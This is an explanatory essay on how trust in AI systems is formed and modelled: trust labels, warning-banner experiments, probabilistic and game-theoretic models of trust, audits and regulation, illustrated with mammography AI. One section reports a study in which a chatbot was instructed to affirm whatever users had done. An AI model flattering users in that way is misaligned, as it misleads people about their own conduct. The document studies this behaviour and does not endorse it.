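The label is another reason for caution because its 35 criteria cover matters such as encryption, continuity of service and equal treatment of users, but not how often an AI's diagnosis is correct. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this omission and warned that a label without accuracy figures could produce "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. People who trust a medical AI more after seeing this label may be assuming that it is accurate, which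 no auditor has checked.

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted the AI to be formally verified, although they understood that kind of seal least.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input, not just the ones tested. For example, it could guarantee that an automated financial adviser never gives a high-risk portfolio to a client who wants low risk. If trust followed the strength of the evidence, such a proof should have a large effect on trust.

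In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues tested this with 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no stated checks, another had one with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German inspection body), a third had one with a formal proof, and a fourth had a human adviser.

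| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding it (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated checks | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

The differences in trust and investment were small enough to be due to chance. But the proof made people feel they understood the adviser better, even though the researchers had told them little about how it worked.

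Half the participants then learned that their imaginary investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, although the message attributed the result partly to the market. The investment result was weaker evidence of the adviser's quality than a proof would be, but it affected trust far more.

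However, a careful reader could reasonably have decided that neither the certificate nor the proof was a reason for more trust. People shown the certified adviser read that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, and people shown the verified one read that the proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes. No real money was at stake either, and each person saw only one adviser. In the Swiss survey, by contrast, the same people rated an AI before and after hearing about the label, which made the difference hard to miss.

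### A warning that changed opinions more than behaviour

Labels can also warn people against trusting an AI too much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation:

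- The first said only that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The third also said that this could harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner made no detectable difference. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and both lowered trust in its performance by 0.11. The warnings were true, so people's trust moved in the right direction. But neither warning reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

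The gap between opinion and influence is less certain than the title suggests. With the two detailed warnings, people's belief that they were right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These drops were not statistically significant, but they are close to the 0.11 drop in performance trust, which was. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was 0.15, and their data don't rule out reductions of about 0.2. The evidence for the gap is stronger for people's willingness to repair the relationship, which the third and most severe banner left almost unchanged. Any improvement was probably no larger than 0.09.

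One explanation is that the warnings changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot without changing how it made them feel. Participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who saw none. Radiologists relate to a mammography AI very differently, so the result may not carry over to screening. But if a hospital warned its radiologists that the AI performs worse on Philips machines, they could report less trust in it and still follow its suggestions, so the hospital would need to check how many of the AI's mistakes they caught after the warning.

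## Trust as a probability

NIST's equation was meant to predict how far a user would trust an AI. Another family of models defines trust as the trustor's prediction about the trustee. The sociologist Diego Gambetta's *Can We Trust Trust?* (1988) defines trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that someone will perform a particular action. Castelfranchi and Falcone objected that a single number doesn't show the reasons behind it. But a trustor can compare a single number directly with the stakes and correct it as evidence comes in.

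Gambetta adds that the trustor makes the estimate before she can monitor the action, or without ever being able to monitor it, and that the action affects what she does. A doctor who uses an AI's score to help decide whether to recall a patient meets both conditions, because the score affects her decision and she may not find out for years whether it was right.

### When a probability is high enough

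The definition leaves open how high the probability has to be. Placing trust is like placing a bet, according to the sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. One of his examples is a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned the London bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon, needing £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from a repair yard. The manager arranged the payment without a contract. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and had a rough idea of the future business it could gain, but he had to guess the chance of repayment. Coleman's rule combines the three quantities:

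**trust if P ÷ (1 − P) > L ÷ G**

P is the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, L is the loss if it isn't, and G is the gain if it is. The expected gain from trusting is greater than the expected loss when P × G is greater than (1 − P) × L, which means P must be greater than L ÷ (L + G). If the Hambros manager expected £10,000 of profit from the shipowner, he had to be more than 95.2% sure of repayment (200,000 ÷ 210,000).

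Suppose a doctor is inclined to recall a woman for more tests, but the AI gives her mammogram a low score. Following the AI spares the woman a needless recall if it is right, but delays treatment of her cancer if it is wrong. A doctor who considers the delay 19 times as bad as the needless recall should follow the AI only if P is above 19/20, or 0.95.

P here is the probability that the AI is right about a woman like this one, which can differ greatly from its overall accuracy. If 1% of screened women have cancer, a useless AI that cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time. The doctor therefore needs figures for the women she would otherwise recall. Suppose 8% of them have cancer. Without the AI, she would have a 0.92 chance of being right if she cleared one of them, so she should recall them all. If 3% of those the AI clears have cancer, P is 0.97 and she should follow it.

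A patient who considers the delay 49 times as bad as the recall would need a P of 0.98. She and her doctor could agree that P is 0.97 and still reach opposite decisions. Coleman's rule can also be used to find the value judgement implied by a threshold. In the Swiss study, raising the threshold for Siemens machines avoided about 1,250 flags and missed two more cancers. That was worthwhile only for someone who considers a missed cancer less than about 625 times as bad as a false alarm.

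The rule assumes that the trustor neither fears nor enjoys risk for its own sake. It also helps the trustor judge when more evidence is worth getting. Coleman observes that trustors look for information that will move their estimate well above or below the critical point. A hospital that needs a probability of 0.95 has a better reason to pay for another test if its estimate is 0.94 than if it is 0.60.

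### How a record becomes a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to calculate the probability from a trustee's record. They designed it for rating online traders, but it applies to anything that succeeds or fails. The model assumes that the trustee has some fixed, unknown probability of success. Before any evidence arrives, it treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Successes then shift the weight towards higher values and failures shift it towards lower ones, producing a curve known as a beta distribution. After r successes and s failures, the average of the curve is:

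**expected value = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)**

With no record, the expected value is 0.5. With seven successes and one failure, it is 0.8, which is closer to 0.5 than the observed success rate of 0.875 because eight cases are weak evidence.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment first saw ten correct suggestions, which gives an expected value of 11/12, or 0.917. That would already be too low for the doctor who needs 0.95. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong, which lowered the value to 39/52, or 0.75.

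An AI that is right in 19 of 20 cases and one that is right in 95 of 100 have the same observed accuracy, 95%, but their expected values are 0.909 and 0.941. A longer record with the same accuracy would bring the value closer to 0.95 without ever reaching it. An AI with no errors would pass after 19 cases, with a value of 20/21, or 0.952. That may seem a small number of cases for a decision about cancer, and the number needed to support a claim depends on more than this average.

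### Separating doubt from disbelief

Gambetta treats 0.5 as the point of uncertainty, midway between complete distrust and complete trust. But an expected value of 0.5 can describe either an AI that nobody has tested or one that was right in 500 of 1,000 cases, and a hospital should test the first and reject the second.

Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, keeps the two apart by dividing an opinion into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which always add up to 1:

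**b = r ÷ (r + s + 2)**

**d = s ÷ (r + s + 2)**

**u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)**

The 2 is the weight that Jøsang normally gives to the starting assumption. As the record grows, the 2 matters less and uncertainty shrinks.

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 correct of 20 | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 95 correct of 100 | 0.931 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.941 |
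| 500 correct of 1,000 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

To get back to one probability, the trustor adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief. That share is the base rate, a, which is the probability she would assume with no evidence about this particular trustee:

**expected value = b + a × u**

The table uses a base rate of 0.5, which often makes little sense. Jøsang gives the example of a stranger who walks into a clinic. The doctor knows nothing about him, so she should estimate his chance of carrying a particular infectious disease from how common it is in the population, rather than assume a 50% chance.

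A hospital could likewise start from the record of similar products. If those products are right 90% of the time, using that base rate raises the expected value from 0.909 to 0.945 for the record of 20 cases, but only from 0.941 to 0.949 for the record of 100. The base rate therefore matters most when there are few cases, and a provider then has the most to gain by suggesting a high one.

Uncertainty in this model depends only on the number of cases. A hundred results from Siemens machines give u = 0.020 whether the hospital uses Siemens or Philips machines, so a low u does not show that the evidence is relevant.

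### Evidence from someone else

Hospitals usually learn about an AI from other people. Jøsang and Ismail handle this by discounting a report according to the trustor's opinion of its source. The trustor multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by her own belief in the source, and counts the remainder as uncertainty.

Suppose another hospital, whose eight earlier reports all turned out to be sound, reports that the AI was right in 95 of 100 cases. Those eight reports give a belief of 0.8 in the source and an uncertainty of 0.2. The discounted opinion of the AI has a belief of 0.745, a disbelief of 0.039 and an uncertainty of 0.216. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion's expected value is 0.853, compared with 0.941 for a hospital that had collected the same results itself.

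Doubt about the source makes the hospital less certain about the AI but doesn't lower its opinion of the AI. If the hospital completely disbelieved the source, its uncertainty would be 1, as if it had never received the report. This is a reasonable way to treat a certificate from an unfamiliar auditor. But the calculation assumes that sources are independent. Two reports that both rely on the provider's own trial should count as one, and the hospital can only avoid counting them twice if the reports include the origin of their results.

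### Deriving trust step by step

Counting successes produces a number, but someone still has to judge whether it is good enough. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) makes that judgement a step in a proof. Its logic is called trustworthy probabilistic typed natural deduction (TPTND). In natural deduction, each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. "Typed" means that every process carries a label for its output, such as "heads" for a coin.

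The central rule compares what a process should do with what it did:

**Trust if |a − f| ≤ ε(n)**

Here a is the stated probability of an output (not Jøsang's base rate), f is how often that output occurred in n runs, and ε(n) is the largest difference between a and f that the user will accept, which can depend on n. If the difference exceeds ε(n), the user derives "UTrust", meaning the process is untrustworthy. The rule needs only the outputs of a process, so a hospital could apply it to commercial software without seeing the code.

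In their examples, D'Asaro and colleagues set the limit with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of probabilities consistent with the results. They derive Trust if the stated probability lies inside the interval. They imagine an unknown die that lands on five in 5 of 10 throws. The interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes the 1/6 of a fair die, so the die is untrustworthy for a betting game. After 20 more throws, the total is 8 fives in 30. The interval now runs from 0.12 to 0.46, which includes 1/6, so the verdict changes to Trust.

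We can replace the die with the AI in the Swiss study. Suppose its provider had stated that its detection rate on images from Siemens machines, 90.5%, applied to all machines, and a hospital checked this against the 35 cancers on images from Philips machines.

1. The stated distribution is "flagged" with probability 0.905 and "missed" with probability 0.095.
2. In 35 runs on cancers, the output was "flagged" 23 times, a frequency of 0.657.
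3. The 95% interval for 23 out of 35 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, and 0.905 lies outside it.
4. The hospital therefore derives UTrust for the AI on Philips machines, relative to the stated distribution.

The verdict depends on the rate the provider stated. The same results would have led to Trust if that rate had been 0.80 or 0.50. The logic tests whether a system behaves as stated, so a provider can pass by stating a lower rate. A system can also fail by performing better than stated. An AI that flagged all 35 cancers would have an interval from about 0.90 to 1, and so would be untrustworthy relative to a stated rate of 0.80. Failing a system for any departure from the stated rate makes sense for a die in a betting game, where any departure from 1/6 is unfair to someone, but patients would not object to an AI that finds more cancers than its provider stated.

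A confidence interval also favours systems with little evidence. Suppose the hospital had seen only five cancers and the AI had flagged three of them. The interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.95, which includes 0.905. The hospital would therefore derive Trust from a worse detection rate than the one that led to UTrust. Here, Trust means only that the results have not yet contradicted the provider's claim. In Jøsang's model, the same five cases give an expected value of 0.571 and an uncertainty of 0.286, which describe the hospital's position better.

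D'Asaro and colleagues also present a proof that certain ways of combining trustworthy processes preserve trust. For two independent processes, the proof relies on the assumption, not true in general, that the error in their combined result is never larger than the larger of the two separate errors. Suppose one program picks out usable images and another flags cancers in them. Each should succeed with probability 0.95 but succeeds 90% of the time, so both pass if the permitted difference is 0.06. Together they should succeed with probability 0.9025 but succeed 81% of the time, a difference of more than 0.09, so the combination fails. A hospital that uses several programs in a row should therefore test the whole sequence, even if every part has passed.

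Primiero and D'Asaro extended TPTND to measure bias. TPTND starts from a description, possibly incomplete, of how likely a process is to give each output. The calculus in Genco and Primiero's *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (2023) instead represents programs and repeated runs of them, and uses those runs to evaluate trust. D'Asaro and colleagues suggest using this calculus to develop a version for Coq, software that checks proofs automatically. A proof checker could confirm that an auditor had applied the rules correctly, but not that the 35 images were the right ones to test.

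### Policy requirements as probabilities

These models can represent many of the properties in the policy lists, though not always as a probability of what the AI does.

| Requirement | Place in the model | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | P | The measure, such as the share of cancers found, and its minimum |
| Reliability | P over a period of use | The period, the conditions and the permitted failures |
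| Robustness | P under disturbance, such as blurred images | The disturbances and the largest permitted fall in P |
| Fairness | A comparison of P between groups | The groups, the metric and the largest permitted gap |
| Transparency | Evidence about P | What to disclose, and to whom |
| Human oversight | P for the doctor and the AI together | What the doctor checks, and how often she must catch an error |
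| Accountability | L, or the trustee's reasons to comply | Who pays, and for what |

A fairness requirement has to specify a metric because reasonable metrics can disagree. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women in one group have cancer and 5 in 1,000 in another. The AI finds 90% of the cancers in both groups and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women in both, so it treats the groups equally by detection rate and by false alarm rate. But 15% of the flagged women in the first group have cancer, compared with 8% in the second, so a flagged woman in the second group is more likely to go through the tests without having cancer. The EU guidelines' requirement to avoid "unfair bias" does not settle whether this AI passes.

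If the AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and the doctor overseeing it catches five of those 10, together they miss five. If she reads less carefully because the AI has cleared the image, and catches only one, they miss nine. An inspector who wants to estimate the probability that oversight will catch the AI's errors has to test the doctor and the AI together.

Accountability can lower the loss. In the shipowner's case, Hambros was what Coleman calls a guarantor, because it would have had to repay the Amsterdam bank that advanced the money. A provider that promised to compensate a hospital for missed cancers would play a similar role. If its promise reduced the hospital's loss from 19 times the gain to 9 times, the hospital would need a P above 0.90 instead of 0.95. The AI would be no better, and a patient whose own loss was unchanged would still need a P above 0.95.

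The AI Act contains more of Coleman's rule than the other policy texts do. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which correspond to (1 − P) and L. But the Act requires only that the risk be acceptable, whereas Coleman compares the expected loss with the expected gain. An inspector could use the accuracy figure in a system's instructions as the stated probability in TPTND, although the provider chooses that figure.

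None of the four main texts sets a minimum P, a ratio of loss to gain or a limit on uncertainty. Accuracy, reliability and robustness translate into the model's variables, but under the rule against adding values, the requirements as a whole do not match the probabilistic account. A hospital could supply the missing numbers, but it would then be testing its own requirement.

### When conditions change

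The beta model assumes that the probability of success stays the same, so a long record can hide a recent change. Suppose an AI was right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and then an update reduced its accuracy to 70%. After 100 more cases, the expected value would still be 0.926.

Jøsang and Ismail address this by gradually discounting old results. Each time a new result arrives, the trustor multiplies the old totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.99, the expected value in this example would fall to about 0.79 after the same 100 cases, which is closer to the true value but still too high.

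But the trustor also loses evidence that may still be relevant. With a factor of 0.99, the record never counts for more than 100 cases, so uncertainty can't fall below about 0.020 however long the AI performs well. Someone also has to guess how quickly conditions will change to choose the factor. If the hospital knows the date of an update, it would do better to start a separate record for the new version.

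### Which cases to count

Every probability in these models depends on which cases the trustor counts as similar. D'Asaro and colleagues show this with commercial software that shortlists CVs. If 3 of the 10 people it shortlists are women, the software passes when compared with the Italian population, about half of whom are women, but fails when compared with a population that is 70% female. Its output is the same in both tests, and the logic has no rule for choosing between the populations. An employer might prefer the general population because its figures are easy to look up, while a rejected applicant might argue for the people who applied.

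A patient may belong to several groups at once, such as women aged 45, women with dense breast tissue, and women scanned on a Philips machine. The AI's record for all women includes many cases unlike hers, but a group that matches her on all three characteristics might contain only five cancers. Narrowing the group makes the evidence more relevant but the estimate less certain, and the formulas don't determine how narrow the group should be.

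The trustor also has to decide what counts as a success. Google's AI had a much lower detection rate once Kelly and colleagues included the cancers found only after screening. The beta formula would produce a precise answer from either record.

### Trustees that respond to trust

Trusting an AI can change the evidence about it. Suppose the AI clears 100 women whom doctors would otherwise have recalled, and five of them have cancer. If the doctors test all 100 anyway, they record 95 successes, which gives an expected value of 0.941. If they follow the AI instead, and only one of the cancers becomes apparent within a year, they record 99 successes and the expected value is 0.980. The AI then passes the doctors' threshold of 0.95 because they trusted it too early. A hospital can reduce the problem by continuing to test a random sample of the women the AI clears.

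People can also build a good record in order to exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Jøsang and Ismail's system can give more weight to expensive transactions, which makes it harder to build a reputation from cheap ones. This makes the deception more expensive, but a large enough fraud would still be profitable. In the beta model, each honest sale is evidence that the next sale will be honest too. The sellers' record did not include what they stood to gain by cheating, so it could not show the buyer why they would behave differently when the price was high enough.

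## Trust as a move in a game

The price of the fake painting on eBay was a better warning than the sellers' ratings, because it showed how much the sellers would gain by cheating. Game theory models that gain as a payoff. Each player chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines each player's payoff. The trustor predicts what the trustee will do by working out which action would give the trustee the highest payoff.

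### Ten dollars and a stranger

In 1995 the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published an experiment now known as the trust game. Two strangers receive $10 each. The first, the trustor, can send any part of her money to the second, the trustee, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The trustee then returns as much as he likes, including nothing. If the trustor sends M dollars and the trustee returns R, they finish with:

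**trustor: 10 − M + R**

**trustee: 10 + 3M − R**

*The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015) explains that a trustee who cares only about money should keep everything, and that a trustor who realises this should send nothing. Both then end up with $10. If she had sent all $10 and he had returned $15, she would have had $15 and he $25.

The pairs played once and anonymously, so nobody could build a reputation or fear revenge. Even so, 30 of the 32 trustors sent something. *Gender and Culture* (Croson and Buchan, 1999) gives the averages as $5.16 sent and $4.66 returned, so the average trustor lost 50 cents. But the amounts returned varied widely. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, of the 28 trustees whose trustors sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or less and 12 returned more than the trustor had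 sent.

In this game, trustworthiness is the trustee's choice to honour trust when betrayal would bring a higher payoff. The accuracy and privacy in a policy list are not choices of this kind. A provider of mammography AI shows trustworthiness in this sense if it reports faults when silence would be more profitable, but not if it reports them because openness wins customers.

*Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes a simpler version by the economist David Kreps. If the trustor refuses to trust, both players get nothing. If she trusts and the trustee honours her trust, both get $10. If he betrays her, he gets $15 and she loses $5. Betrayal therefore earns him an extra $5, so an expected penalty of more than $5 would make honouring her trust the selfish choice. With such a penalty, a hospital could depend on its provider even if the provider were not trustworthy in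 the game's sense, much as the women in Potter's example could rely on an employer who feared the law.

The amount people send in the trust game measures more than trust. In an experiment described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, James Cox compared the usual game with one where the second player could not return anything. People sent an average of $5.97 in the usual game and $3.63 in the other, so much of what looks like trust may be generosity. Expectations matter too, since trustors in Croson and Buchan's experiment sent more when they expected more in return.

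Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent depended on whether the partner was simulated. The average amount sent, $5.16, is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat a machine.

People may also demand better odds from a person than from a lottery. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered people a sure payoff of 10 or a gamble that paid 15 if it went well and 8 if it went badly. By Coleman's rule, someone who cares only about the money should gamble if the chance of success is above 2/7 (about 0.29). Participants required a higher chance when another person's choice decided the result than when a lottery did. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi explain the difference as an aversion to betrayal. The probabilistic account has no variable for this aversion, because the chance of losing is the same in both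 cases. A patient might similarly accept some errors from an AI, but not the same number if they came from a fault that its provider had hidden.

### Signs that are hard to fake

A hospital can't see whether a provider would honour its trust, so it looks for signs. In *Trust in Signs* (2001), Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta pointed out that the hospital then has to decide whether to trust the signs. An untrustworthy provider has good reason to copy whatever a trustworthy one displays. A sign separates the two only if faking it costs the untrustworthy provider more than it would gain:

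**cost to the trustworthy < benefit of being trusted < cost to the untrustworthy**

A guarantee can meet this condition. Suppose a contract is worth €150,000 to a provider, which offers to pay the hospital €20,000 for every missed cancer beyond 10 in 100. If its AI misses 8% of cancers, the provider should expect to pay about €8,000 per 100 cancers, because the AI will sometimes miss more than 10 by chance. If its AI misses 20%, the provider should expect to pay about €200,000, which is more than the contract is worth. The offer is good evidence about the AI if the provider knows its own error rate and the hospital follows patients for long enough to count the missed cancers.

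A high price alone does not make a sign informative. If an auditor charges €100,000 and passes everyone, a hospital learns from the certificate only that the provider had €100,000 to spend.

The same reasoning applies to the CE mark. Printing it costs almost nothing, so its value as a signal depends on the assessment behind it and the penalty for using it falsely. An outside assessor makes the mark harder to fake if the assessor's tests would fail a bad product. With self-assessment, a dishonest provider can declare that it has met a requirement without doing the work. If meeting the requirement costs €2 million, the provider saves that amount by lying. The declaration is then informative only if dishonest providers expect to lose more than €2 million by being caught.

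### How many providers to audit

Whether they expect that depends on the fine and the chance of having to pay it. A provider that cares only about money will break a rule if:

**chance of being caught × fine < saving from breaking the rule**

If skipping a duty saves €2 million and the fine is €15 million, the chance of being caught must be at least 2/15, or about 13.3%, to remove the financial incentive. If audits always found violations, the regulator would have to audit 13.3% of providers. If audits found only half of the violations, it would have to audit 26.7%.

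Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. An alternative limit of 3% of turnover lowers that maximum for small firms and small mid-caps and raises it for very large companies. The table shows how these limits affect four providers that would each save €2 million.

| Provider | Turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught needed to deter it | Share to audit if audits find half of violations |
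|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €20 million | €0.6 million | Even certainty is too little | Even auditing everyone is too little |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | 0.667 | Even auditing everyone is too little |
| Larger company | €400 million | €15 million | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Very large company | €10 billion | €300 million | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The small firm could skip the duty, pay the maximum fine and still be €1.4 million better off. Losing its market is the greater threat to such a firm, since authorities can also make a provider withdraw its product. If withdrawal would cost the firm €5 million in profit, a 0.36 chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The very large company may be harder to deter than it looks, because it might save far more than €2 million by skipping the duty.

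Authorities can impose fines below the maximum. If the larger company expected a fine of €5 million, the regulator would have to catch it with probability 0.4. If audits found half of the violations, the regulator would have to audit 80% of such companies.

Article 99 also penalises misleading an authority that asks for information, with a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Suppose a regulator asks the larger company whether it performed the duty. If it did not, admitting this would cost it €15 million. Lying would cost €22.5 million if the regulator discovered the lie and imposed both fines in full, and nothing if it did not. Lying would cost less on average if the chance of discovery was below two-thirds.

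So far the regulator has audited as often as the calculation requires, but in a full inspection game it also has something to gain or lose. Suppose each audit costs €100,000, and the regulator values the harm prevented by finding a violation at €2 million. If audits find half of the violations, auditing is worthwhile only when more than 10% of providers are breaking the rule. Below 10%, the regulator would rather save the money, but if it stops auditing, breaking the rule becomes profitable again. The game is in equilibrium only when 10% of providers break the rule and the regulator audits 26.7% of all providers.

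A bigger fine would not change the 10% violation rate, because that is the rate at which an audit is just worth its cost. If the fine doubled to €30 million, the regulator could deter providers with half as many audits, and it would cut its audit rate to 13.3%. A regulator can prevent these violations by committing in advance to a high enough audit rate. If the law required it to audit 30% of providers every year, all of them would do better to comply. The audits would then find almost nothing, so someone looking for savings could easily mistake them for waste.

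### Users who judge the regulator

Evolutionary game theory studies similar problems without assuming that everyone calculates the best move. Players copy others who are doing better, so successful behaviour spreads through a population.

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled three populations: users who adopt or refuse an AI, developers who may pay extra to make it safe, and regulators who may pay to enforce the rules. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing, so regulators that don't enforce the rules always do better and the others copy them. Developers then stop paying for safety, however large the official fine, because nobody imposes it. Users end up adopting unsafe AI if it does them more good than harm, and refusing it otherwise.

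One of the two remedies tested, a reward for regulators that catch unsafe developers, helped only when the AI was not too risky for users. It could also produce cycles. Once most developers were safe, regulators had few unsafe ones to catch and stopped enforcing, so unsafe developers returned.

The other remedy was conditional trust, in which users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt, so a lax regulator gets nothing. With funding set at 4 in the model's units, the populations could reach safe AI, effective regulation and full trust when enforcement cost 0.5. When enforcement cost 5, more than the funding, conditional trust was not enough. It could also leave users worse off, because they refused unsafe AI that would still have been useful to them.

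The result relies heavily on regulators losing money when the public distrusts them. This is plausible for a private audit firm, which may lose clients along with its reputation, but less so for a public agency that taxpayers fund whether or not patients trust AI. Users in the model also know the regulator's record, but a woman going for screening probably doesn't know which body supervises the AI's provider.

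Users could instead learn about developers from journalists. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled users who could pay for media reports that identified a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q. If every user follows these reports, a safe developer sells to a share q of users and an unsafe one to 1 − q. Making safe AI therefore pays only if:

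**(2q − 1) × value of full adoption > extra cost of safety**

If full adoption is worth €4 million to a developer and safety costs €2 million, the reports must be right more than 75% of the time for the developer to gain by investing in safety. If the reports are no more accurate than a coin toss, the developer has no reason to pay for safety, however many people read them. The same condition would apply to a testing laboratory whose verdicts guided every hospital's purchases. In the simulations, safe AI also failed to spread when the reports or the safety measures cost too much.

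### Trust as checking less often

In these models, every user either adopts an AI or refuses it, so the models don't distinguish adoption from trust. But a doctor who doesn't trust an AI may still use it because her hospital requires it, and check every result.

In *When to (or Not to) Trust Intelligent Machines* (2021), Han, Perret and Powers distinguished trust from cooperation by defining trust as checking a partner less often. They studied a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat, and checking what the other player did lowers a player's own payoff. A trusting player checks every round until her partner has cooperated often enough, and after that checks only occasionally. If she catches her partner cheating, she goes back to checking every round. When checking lowered the payoff enough, this strategy did better than checking every round.

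Suppose a doctor checks an AI's first three results and then a random quarter of the next seven. She makes 4.75 checks on average instead of 10. If the AI gets worse after she starts to trust it, the first bad result she catches will be, on average, the fourth. The model includes a strategy that exploits this delay by cooperating until the partner trusts it and then cheating, like the eBay sellers who made honest sales first.

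Occasional checking also has an advantage when partners make honest mistakes. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and found that trusting players could preserve cooperation by overlooking some accidental errors, while players who checked every round retaliated after the first error. The trusting strategy increased cooperation most in games where cheating was very tempting.

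A hospital could measure this kind of trust without asking doctors how they feel, by using its records to count how often they review an image after seeing the AI's score. But the count would not show why a doctor skipped the review. A radiologist who skipped reviews because he had too many images to read would appear to trust the AI as much as one who skipped them after carefully testing it.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to users and AI developers. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, some never adopt it, some check constantly, and others adjust how often they check based on what they find. Users who check stop using an AI they find unsafe. The model has no separate regulator, but developers incur a penalty when someone adopts their unsafe AI.

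Three outcomes can be stable: users refuse unsafe AI, users adopt unsafe AI, or users adopt safe AI. The third is stable only if the penalty for unsafe AI is greater than the cost of making it safe.

When the penalty is smaller, safety depends on users who check. In one of the simulations, adoption over ten rounds was worth 4 to a developer, safety cost 0.5 and the penalty was 0.1. The payoffs for the developer were:

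| Users | Developer's payoff from safe AI | Developer's payoff from unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Check and leave if the AI is unsafe | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With a mixture of these users, unsafe AI becomes more profitable than safe AI once about 89% of them never check, so about 11% who do check are enough to protect everyone else. But each user does better by leaving the checking to others, because checking lowers their payoff and safe AI works equally well for those who don't check. As more users copy those who don't check, the protection disappears.

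In the simulations, developers made safe AI and users adopted it when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and users eventually refused to adopt it. In other simulations, users learned by trial and error instead of copying. Safe AI then survived higher checking costs, because some users kept trying strategies that involved checking.

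Bashir and colleagues conclude that users should not trust AI fully. Under their payoffs, this holds only when the penalty is too small to deter unsafe AI. With a penalty of 1, unsafe AI would earn the developer only 3 from users who never check, less than the 3.5 from safe AI. But the penalty in the model is automatic, while a real regulator has to catch the provider first. A €15 million fine with a 10% chance of being caught is an expected penalty of €1.5 million, which would not deter a provider that saves €2 million by offering unsafe AI. Hospitals would still need to check the AI themselves. A law that made checking easier, for example by requiring providers to share test results, could do as much good as a larger fine.

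### What the models cannot show

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these models for real hospitals and providers. Under their assumptions, the simulations show that expensive checking makes safety more fragile, but the 89% threshold is not an estimate of how many radiologists can safely stop checking. Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions.

An AI in these models is either safe or unsafe, but the one in the Swiss mammography study did well on Siemens machines and worse on Philips machines. Users in the models who check an AI learn immediately whether it is safe, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. Users can also drop an AI after one bad round, but a hospital may have signed a five-year contract. Alalawi and colleagues note that their model does not let users choose between products, does not let developers move to countries with weaker rules, and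 does not fully capture the race between AI companies.

The models are more useful for identifying a policy's assumptions. A government that expects fines to make AI trustworthy assumes that someone will impose them, and the basic version of Alalawi's model shows what can happen if nobody has a reason to.

### Who is the player?

Most of these models treat the company as the trustee and the AI as its product. This suits a mammography AI, which has nothing to gain by hiding a fault and cannot pay a fine. The hospital plays the game with the company, which decides whether to test updates and report failures. The regulator is also a trustee, because patients and hospitals depend on it for audits it might prefer to skip.

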